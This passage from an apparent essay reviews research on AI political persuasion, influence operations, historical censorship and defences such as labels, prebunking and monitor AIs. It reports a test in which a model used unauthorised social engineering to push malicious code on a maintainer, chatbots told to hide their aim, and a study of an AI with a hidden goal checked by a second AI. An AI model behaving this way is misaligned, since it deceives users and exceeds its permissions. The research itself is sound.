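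Campaigns have begun trying to influence what chatbots say about candidates. Run for Something, a left-leaning organisation that encourages people to stand for office, built a system called CampSight that shows candidates what chatbots say about them, which was often very little. In the Denver area, a candidate for the board of the transit district found that chatbots did not treat the race as real. He created a profile on Ballotpedia, an election information website, and got profiles for his opponents too, because the site would not otherwise have listed the race. Consultants now advise candidates to appear on Wikipedia, on the discussion site Reddit and in Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages that developers use to train models. Jordan Haines, who leads the CampSight team, thinks candidates have an "immense" amount of control over what chatbots say, more than they realise.

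Haines sells no product to worried candidates' rivals, but he does have a tool to promote, and the Denver case mainly shows that someone can control what chatbots say when there are few competing sources. One new profile adds little to the millions of pages about a presidential candidate, but in a transit board race it may be nearly everything a chatbot can find. Voters are also easiest to sway in such obscure races, as the leaflet for the North Carolina judge showed. If chatbots change election results in the next few years, they will probably do so first in contests that few people follow.

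The Denver candidate also made his opponents more visible, as the contest model predicts. Rivals who can all edit the same public sources will largely cancel out one another's efforts. The outcome would be different if one side could plant material the others didn't notice, or if the company running the chatbot took a side.

A bigger audience for chatbots may also change fewer political views than its size suggests. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* predicts that AI will reinforce existing habits, so the people who question a chatbot closely about politics would mostly be those who already read the news. They are harder to persuade because they know more and have firmer views. Voters who ask a chatbot only once, such as while queuing at the polling station, are easier to influence but are exposed to much less of what it says.

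### Influence operations

Covert operators don't have to follow campaign law or admit who they are, so they ought to be the most eager users of persuasive AI. The AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) describes recent cases in which influence campaigns used AI to produce content quickly in many languages, extremist groups used it to recruit on a larger scale, and people linked to states used it to build false identities and get hired by Western companies. The institute adds that such examples don't show how well AI influence works.

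There is little evidence on results, and most of it shows failure. Since 2024, OpenAI has published reports on influence operations that used ChatGPT, including some from Russia, China and Iran. Tadepalli notes that none of the five operations in the first report scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale. This six-point scale runs from posts that stay within one community to operations that provoke a policy response or a call for violence. Many operators used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

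The models in that first report are now several generations old, but the operators lacked readers, and better writing would not have given them any. Newer cases have the same gap. In one, a watchdog group called the Midas Project found hundreds of fake accounts arguing that Nvidia should be free to sell chips to China. Tadepalli doubts that a nameless account posting a slick one-liner has ever changed anyone's mind. He may well be right, but he is relying on what people notice, and few people can say where they picked up an opinion.

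The case for worrying more is that AI personas could be coordinated. Olejnik (2026), in *Weaponising AI*, expects operators to run many at once, each keeping the same identity across platforms and elections. He imagines a local candidate whose system chats with voters about housing and reframes the argument if a voter turns out to care more about schools than transport. The operation could run on one laptop and leave no clear trail. In his research, the design of the persona mattered more than the choice of model, and AI agents became more convincing and more ideologically focused when they had to answer a counter-argument.

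Olejnik's account adds little about individual persuasion, because he takes his evidence of its power from the same survey experiments. The reframing in his example is a kind of personalisation, which added less than half a point in the largest of those experiments. He also expects every side in an election to have these tools soon, and rival efforts tend to cancel out when each side has equal access.

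A group of accounts under common control, often called an AI swarm, can make an opinion look popular in a way that a single chatbot can't. In Granovetter's and Edmond's models of revolt, a swarm could change the outcome by changing people's view of what their neighbours thought, even if it changed nobody's view of the government. The largest gap in the evidence on AI and political instability is the effect of swarms on what people think others believe. The survey experiments didn't measure it, and neither did Kalla's study, in which each participant talked to one chatbot in private.

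An AI swarm can fill a comment section, but it can't fake a crowd in the street. People deciding whether to risk arrest by protesting will probably check whether others are actually outside before they trust what they see online.

### Whether anyone would notice a successful campaign

An unauthorised experiment on Reddit suggests that a small, covert attempt at AI persuasion can go unnoticed for months. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) analyses the comments it left behind. Over four months, 34 AI accounts posted more than 1,500 comments, or about 12 a day in total. They tailored replies to individual users by inferring their age, gender, ethnicity and politics from earlier posts. Some accounts claimed professional authority, some described personal traumas, and some posed as members of a particular racial or religious group. Moderators and users objected strongly, but only after the experiment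 had ended.

OpenAI's reports can cover only operators who used its products, and other sources are unlikely to offer much better evidence. As of January 2026, Olejnik knew of no state agency or platform that systematically identified influence operations making large-scale use of AI. He also points out that an operator who uses a company's hosted model risks detection by that company, while one who runs an open model on a private computer does not.

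This skews the record towards failure. Suppose there are 100 operations, 90 clumsy and ten skilled, and investigators catch half of the clumsy ones but only one in 20 of the skilled. On average they catch 45 clumsy operations and half a skilled one. Skilled operations would be 10 percent of the total but only about 1 percent of the known cases, and a reader of the reports would conclude that almost all operators are incompetent.

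The same reasoning could justify believing in any hidden campaign, but large campaigns are harder to hide. Suppose each account has a 1 percent chance, over four months, of making a mistake that exposes its whole network. A network of 34 accounts then has a 71 percent chance of staying hidden, and a network of 340 has only a 3 percent chance. Large covert campaigns should therefore come to light fairly often, even when small ones don't. Better AI raises the size at which exposure becomes likely, however. If more convincing personas cut the risk per account to 0.1 percent, the network of 340 would also have a 71 percent chance of staying hidden.

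An operation that swung a national election by ten points would show up in the returns and the polls even if nobody found its accounts. The lack of any such case is therefore fairly strong evidence that nobody has done this, but it is not evidence against operations that moved a few thousand votes or a few dozen people.

Persuading a few dozen people can matter even if average opinion barely changes. If an extremist group's chatbot contacts a million people, 1 percent reply, and one in a thousand of those joins, the group gains ten members, and no survey would detect a change in opinion. An operator might also need to persuade only one person in the right position. In a test in the summer of 2026, the AI Security Institute found that a model trying to solve a cybersecurity challenge had used social engineering without permission to try to get the human maintainer of an open-source project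 to accept malicious code. Kramer likewise needed his manual to convince only magistrates, and a study of average opinion in their towns would have missed its influence.

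## How audiences and institutions resist persuasion

If a new medium gives persuaders an advantage, the damage depends partly on how quickly audiences and institutions adapt. Audiences may learn to doubt the medium, and institutions may restrict it or use it to reply. Institutions took decades to develop an effective defence against printed persuasion, and there is very little evidence on whether readers became harder to fool.

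### Counter-propaganda, licensing and the Index

Controls on printing are almost as old as the press. *Freedom of the Press?* (Becker, Pino and Vidal-Robert, 2021) describes how, in 1479, Pope Sixtus IV allowed the rector of the University of Cologne to punish printers of heretical books. Spain introduced permits for printing and importing books in 1502. In 1521 the Edict of Worms banned people in the Empire from reading or owning Luther's works, but the Empire had too many rulers and presses for anyone to enforce the ban everywhere.

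Catholic theologians also replied to Luther in print. One of the best known was Johann Eck, who had debated him at Leipzig in 1519. Their replies did not drive the reformers out of the market, even in Catholic cities. In the Empire's Catholic cities, the share of editions by authors whom the Church banned at some point did not peak until around 1550. In its Protestant cities, that share peaked at about 60 percent.

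The University of Paris issued the first systematic index of forbidden books in 1544, 27 years after Luther's theses. Louvain followed in 1546 and Venice in 1549. Rome published its own in 1559 and a revised version, with general rules for censors, in 1564.

To measure the effect of these lists, Becker and his co-authors used a catalogue of about 710,000 editions. They recorded whether each author's work was printed in each city and decade, and compared banned authors with others before and after each ban. Before the Paris index, an author about to be listed had a 2.3 percent chance of being printed in a given decade in any one city within 500 kilometres of Paris. The index lowered that chance by 1.5 percentage points, or about two thirds. The Louvain index reduced the chance by half and the Venetian one by about three quarters. Banned and permitted authors had followed similar trends before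 the bans, so the drop probably wasn't just due to banned authors going out of fashion.

Historians describe Parisian printers losing business to Lyon and the Netherlands, where the Paris theologians had little power. But forbidden authors also lost ground in nearby cities outside France, so this shift can't explain the whole fall.

From 1559 onwards, the Catholic indexes of banned books had no detectable effect on Protestant authors, although two of the Italian indexes still reduced the printing of other banned writers. Becker and colleagues suggest that the Church acted too late to stop Protestantism but in time to contain dissent among Catholics. A simpler explanation for the area around Rome is that banned Protestants had only a 0.1 percent chance of being in print there even before the Roman index, so there was almost nothing left to suppress. Around Munich the chance was 2.4 percent,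 and the index of 1582 had no measurable effect on it. Many of the presses near Munich were in Protestant territory, where a Catholic ban had no force.

Censorship therefore depended more on who governed a city than on how long the city had had printing presses. Venice had many presses but left its printers mostly alone until 1547. In *Censorship, industry structure, and creativity*, Comino, Galasso and Graziano attribute the change to a shift in the European balance of power that altered Venice's relationship with the papacy. Venetian officials then inspected books at the customs house and in shops, burned forbidden ones and fined the people who held them.

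The Church also rewarded printers who cooperated. A licence gave them access to Catholic buyers everywhere. The University of Oregon's *Catholic Reformation* cites Christophe Plantin of Antwerp, who published more than 40 editions of one approved prayer book. The Church put a popular Spanish prayer book of 1560 on its list of forbidden books. Forbidden books circulated underground or came from presses the censors could not reach.

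Catholic censors banned much more than Protestant propaganda. The Roman index of 1559 condemned about 1,000 writings, and more than half of them contained nothing against religion but were banned because their authors had left the Catholic faith. Works by Aristotle and Cicero were listed because a Protestant had written a preface to them. Cities that printed more forbidden authors also attracted more prominent thinkers and grew faster. In a later summary, Becker, Pino and Vidal-Robert (2022) conclude that the Church lost creative minds by suppressing dissent. That is plausible, though a thriving commercial city might have attracted both scholars and forbidden books for other reasons.

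### What readers learned

Nobody surveyed sixteenth-century readers about their trust in pamphlets, so the closest measure of belief in this research is the number of places named after saints. The Paris index reduced the printing of banned authors by 2.0 percentage points in cities surrounded by many such places and by 0.9 points in other cities. Some printers may have obeyed out of conviction, or the Church may have had more power in those regions. In either case, the result doesn't show how readers responded, because it only measures what was printed.

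Familiarity with print may not have made people immune to printed falsehoods. Printers were still reissuing the *Malleus maleficarum*, a witch-hunting manual for magistrates, in the early seventeenth century, well over a hundred years after Gutenberg. One manual is hardly a fair sample of what people read, but a public that had learned to distrust printed conspiracy theories should have bought few copies.

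### Are people naturally vigilant?

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier thinks that people don't have to learn to resist persuasion. In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), he argues that evolution can't have made humans gullible. If listeners had believed whatever they heard, speakers would have exploited them until listening no longer benefited them. People therefore compare a claim with what they already believe, look for good reasons to accept it, and keep track of which sources are competent and well-meaning. On this view, most mass persuasion fails, and propaganda works mainly on people who already agree with it. The small effects of campaign adverts and the backlash against Nazi radio in some German cities both fit this account.

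If Mercier is right, people should notice when an adviser keeps giving them bad advice. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments. Participants answered 30 questions, mostly about physics and probability, and then discussed five of them with an adviser for up to five minutes each. In the first three experiments, the adviser was an AI. It argued for the correct answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations, depending on the group. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's answer.

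In the third experiment, the last question was one that the participant had answered correctly and confidently. Some participants had learned the right answer after each earlier conversation. Among them, an AI that had always been right talked 67 percent out of their correct answer, compared with 21 percent for one that had always been wrong. Among participants who received no feedback, the figures were 38 percent for the reliable AI and 48 percent for the unreliable one, so there was no evidence that they were warier of the unreliable AI.

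People without feedback rated the unreliable AI as more deceptive but didn't act on their suspicion. Even with feedback, when participants were unsure of their answer, 61 percent followed an AI that they had seen fail four times and had rated 2.5 out of 7 for reliability.

The experiments also partly support Mercier. When participants were 90 percent confident, the AI was about 17 percentage points more successful arguing for the truth than for a falsehood. At 50 percent confidence, the difference was only about one point. So people who know something have some protection, but they are not the ones most likely to ask a chatbot. People who said they were experts in a subject were no harder to persuade than others, but people who enjoy effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade.

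Physics puzzles are not a fair test of political judgement. Chatbots usually know more physics than undergraduates, so deferring to one is often sensible, and nobody paid the participants for correct answers. People may guard their political opinions more carefully, but they also get less feedback in politics, and feedback was what made the participants wary.

Five conversations in one sitting are also a poor substitute for years of use. *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) provides a dataset that covers a somewhat longer period. Each of 770 Italian adults had four weekly conversations with the same model about climate change, anxiety over mathematics or health misinformation, and reported after each one how far their opinion had changed. Researchers can use the data to check whether people grow more resistant from week to week, but they will have to allow for dropouts, because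 2,644 people registered and those who disliked arguing with an AI were probably the first to leave.

### AI labels and disclosure of intent

AI persuasion would be limited if people dismissed any argument they knew came from a machine. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* raises this possibility but finds little evidence for it. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, tested it on 1,601 Americans in July 2024. Each participant read a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and did not name an author to the rest.

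The messages raised support by 9.7 points on a 100-point scale. Messages with an AI label raised it by 0.1 points more than those without a label, with a range from −1.7 to 2.0. Nearly everyone in the AI-label group believed the label, so disbelief doesn't explain the small difference.

Some earlier studies found that people responded less favorably to arguments attributed to AI. The survey article *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as AI-written. But that experiment asked people for their opinions of the arguments, and an argument can change people's minds even if they rate it poorly.

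Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required providers to make sure that people know when they are talking to an AI. In the week before the rule took effect, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) ran an experiment, reported in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, in which 1,500 UK adults talked to the same persuasive chatbot about one of 60 policies. The chatbot moved opinion by 12.6 points among people who saw no label and 13.1 points among those who saw a prominent AI label. At least 98 percent of each group knew they were talking to an AI, so the label gave them almost no new information.

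A third group saw the same label along with the chatbot's instructions, which told it what position to argue for and to hide its aim. Opinion in this group moved by only 6.3 points. Disclosing the chatbot's purpose therefore removed about half of its effect, while the label alone removed none. The EU rule may still help with posts and pictures whose origin is unclear, but it is unlikely to make chatbots less persuasive.

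Disclosing intent can hurt honest campaigns. Participants who saw the instructions found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported harsher penalties for it. A health ministry that openly used a chatbot to promote vaccination might face the same reaction. A disclosure rule would mainly restrain the campaigns that obey it, because covert operators would not disclose anything.

### Warnings and prebunking

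A general warning can help protect people from AI persuasion without relying on the persuader's honesty. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Before a conversation about politics with an AI, some participants read a few sentences explaining that people can instruct language models to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may present only one side of an issue. The warning reduced the change in opinion by 48 percent (range 37 to 60). Also telling participants which side the AI would take made no clear further difference.

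The reduction was about two points on a 100-point scale, so there was little persuasion for the warning to prevent. The percentage is also more uncertain than the range suggests, because the study had no group without a conversation. People who give an extreme rating tend to give a milder one the second time anyway. Because the AI usually argued against the participant's starting position, any such drift would count as persuasion that the warning failed to stop, and the warning's true effect could be larger than 48 percent. It could also be smaller, because some participants may have reported less change to look independent after being warned.

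Warnings are a simple form of prebunking, which means preparing people for manipulation before they meet it. The idea goes back to the psychologist William McGuire, who proposed in 1961 that weak versions of an argument could work like a vaccine. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) describes a field experiment that showed 90-second videos about manipulative techniques as YouTube ads to about 5.4 million users. Prebunking is evidently cheap enough to use on a whole population.

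Evidence that prebunking improves people's judgement is mixed. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 33 experiments, with 37,075 participants, in which prebunking helped people tell reliable from unreliable information without making them distrust everything. It also cites five studies of prebunking against emotional manipulation, in which people learned to recognise the technique but got better at telling true from false only when they were also reminded to think about accuracy.

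Poonsiriwong and colleagues' experiment compared advance briefings with warnings during a conversation. A chatbot helped 150 people plan a trip and prepare a presentation, and at set points it used tricks such as flattery or favouring a brand. Without protection, participants followed its slanted recommendations 71.7 percent of the time. Warnings at the moment of manipulation reduced this to 53.7 percent, while briefings had no significant effect. With only about 30 people in each group, the lack of a significant effect is weak evidence against briefings. Eighty percent of participants never flagged a manipulative message. The live warnings changed what people did but did not make them better at spotting manipulation themselves.

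More active training may help as well. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), participants learned how language models work by playing the part of one in training. Their odds of giving in to a persuasive AI were 42 percent lower than those of a control group. If half of the control group gave in, about 37 percent of the trained group would have. Among those who gave in, trained participants gave more than the others to a charity but less to an AI that was trying to get money out of them. They seem to have become more selective rather than just less generous.

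None of these results shows how long the protection lasts. The experiments on warnings and disclosure measured opinions right after the conversation. Participants in Jones and colleagues' study were still following bad advice after four bad conversations. Computer security research has also found that people stop noticing warnings they see often, although changing a warning's appearance slows this. People could soon ignore a notice at the top of every chatbot window, as many do with cookie banners.

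### AI tools that watch other AI

A personal AI adviser could give warnings only when they seem necessary. Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Wardens*, tested this with 120 people who made decisions such as whom to hire or where to invest. An AI with a hidden goal achieved it 65.4 percent of the time. When a second AI monitored the conversation and sent private advice to the user, the figure fell to 30.4 percent, even though the second model was weaker than the first.

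The adviser also made people too suspicious of honest assistants, whose success rate fell by 8.6 percentage points. The benefit against manipulative assistants was larger, at 35 points, but most conversations are honest. If five conversations in 100 were manipulative, the adviser would prevent about two bad decisions and cause about eight. Assuming that both kinds of mistake matter equally, it would do more good than harm only if at least one conversation in five were manipulative. The two kinds often don't matter equally. In a task about access to files, for example, people whom the adviser had made cautious usually found a safer way to give the honest assistant what it needed.

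People may also come to depend on AI to spot misinformation. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) followed 67 people for a month as they sorted real news items from fake ones. Discussing an item with an AI improved their accuracy by 21 percent, but when they judged new items alone, they did 15.3 percent worse in the fourth week than at the start. The sample is small and boredom may explain some of the decline, but there was no sign that a month of AI help had improved their unaided judgment.

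Such tools also require people to trust whoever runs them. A government that controlled the checking system could use it to discredit accurate criticism, much as the censors of 1559 banned books that contained nothing against religion.

### The costs of general distrust

An audience that believes nothing is safe from false messages but also misses true ones. Suppose that 90 of every 100 political claims a reader sees are true, and that the reader believes 80 percent of the true ones and 40 percent of the false ones. The reader then holds 72 true beliefs and four false ones. If the reader becomes a quarter less likely to believe any claim, true or false, those numbers fall to 54 and three, which means losing 18 true beliefs to avoid one false one.

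Distrust also helps people who want to deny real evidence. A minister who is filmed taking a bribe, for example, can claim that the video is fake. Few viewers will accept the denial if they think that one such video in 50 is fake, but if they think that half are, the denial is as believable as the video. The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron call this advantage the liar's dividend. It depends on the public knowing that forgery is easy, even if nothing has been forged, so a campaign to warn people about fakes could increase it.

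The best evidence on how people react to such a warning is fairly encouraging. For *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, Campante, Durante and colleagues (2026) worked with the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a respected German newspaper. In early 2025, 17,199 of its readers took one of two picture quizzes. One asked readers to tell AI-generated pictures from real ones, and they were right only 28 percent of the time. The other asked where news pictures came from, and readers got 88 percent right.

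The AI quiz made readers considerably more worried about misinformation, by 0.3 standard deviations. It also lowered their trust in every news source they were asked about, including the newspaper itself. On average, trust fell only slightly, by about 0.05 standard deviations in the latest results and 0.1 in Campante and colleagues' earlier summary. Yet readers who took the AI quiz visited the newspaper's website 2.5 percent more often over the next three days. After five months, about 3 percent of them had cancelled their subscriptions, compared with about 4 percent of the other group.

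The researchers explain this with a model in which readers care about how sources compare. If fakes make every source less reliable but a good newspaper can filter some of them out, its advantage over the alternatives grows even as trust in it falls. The trust ratings fit this account, because trust fell proportionally more in the source that readers already trusted less. On a scale from 0 to 3, trust in the newspaper fell by about 0.02 from 2.9, or less than 1 percent, while trust in the social network X fell by 0.03 from about 0.25, or roughly 12 percent.

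It is unclear how long the worry lasted. A survey of a different sample a year later found no remaining effect on concern about misinformation. The extra visits came from heavy readers, while light readers did not change their habits. Of the participants, 94 percent already subscribed to a serious newspaper, so they had a good source of news to turn to when they became suspicious.

People whose most trusted source is a partisan channel or a conspiracy website might also come to rely on it more. The model treats a source the same way whether it is reliable or its audience only believes it is. Campante and colleagues plan to study partisanship next. The experiment can't settle whether awareness of fakes would bring a divided public together around careful reporting or push it further apart, which would be more dangerous for political stability.
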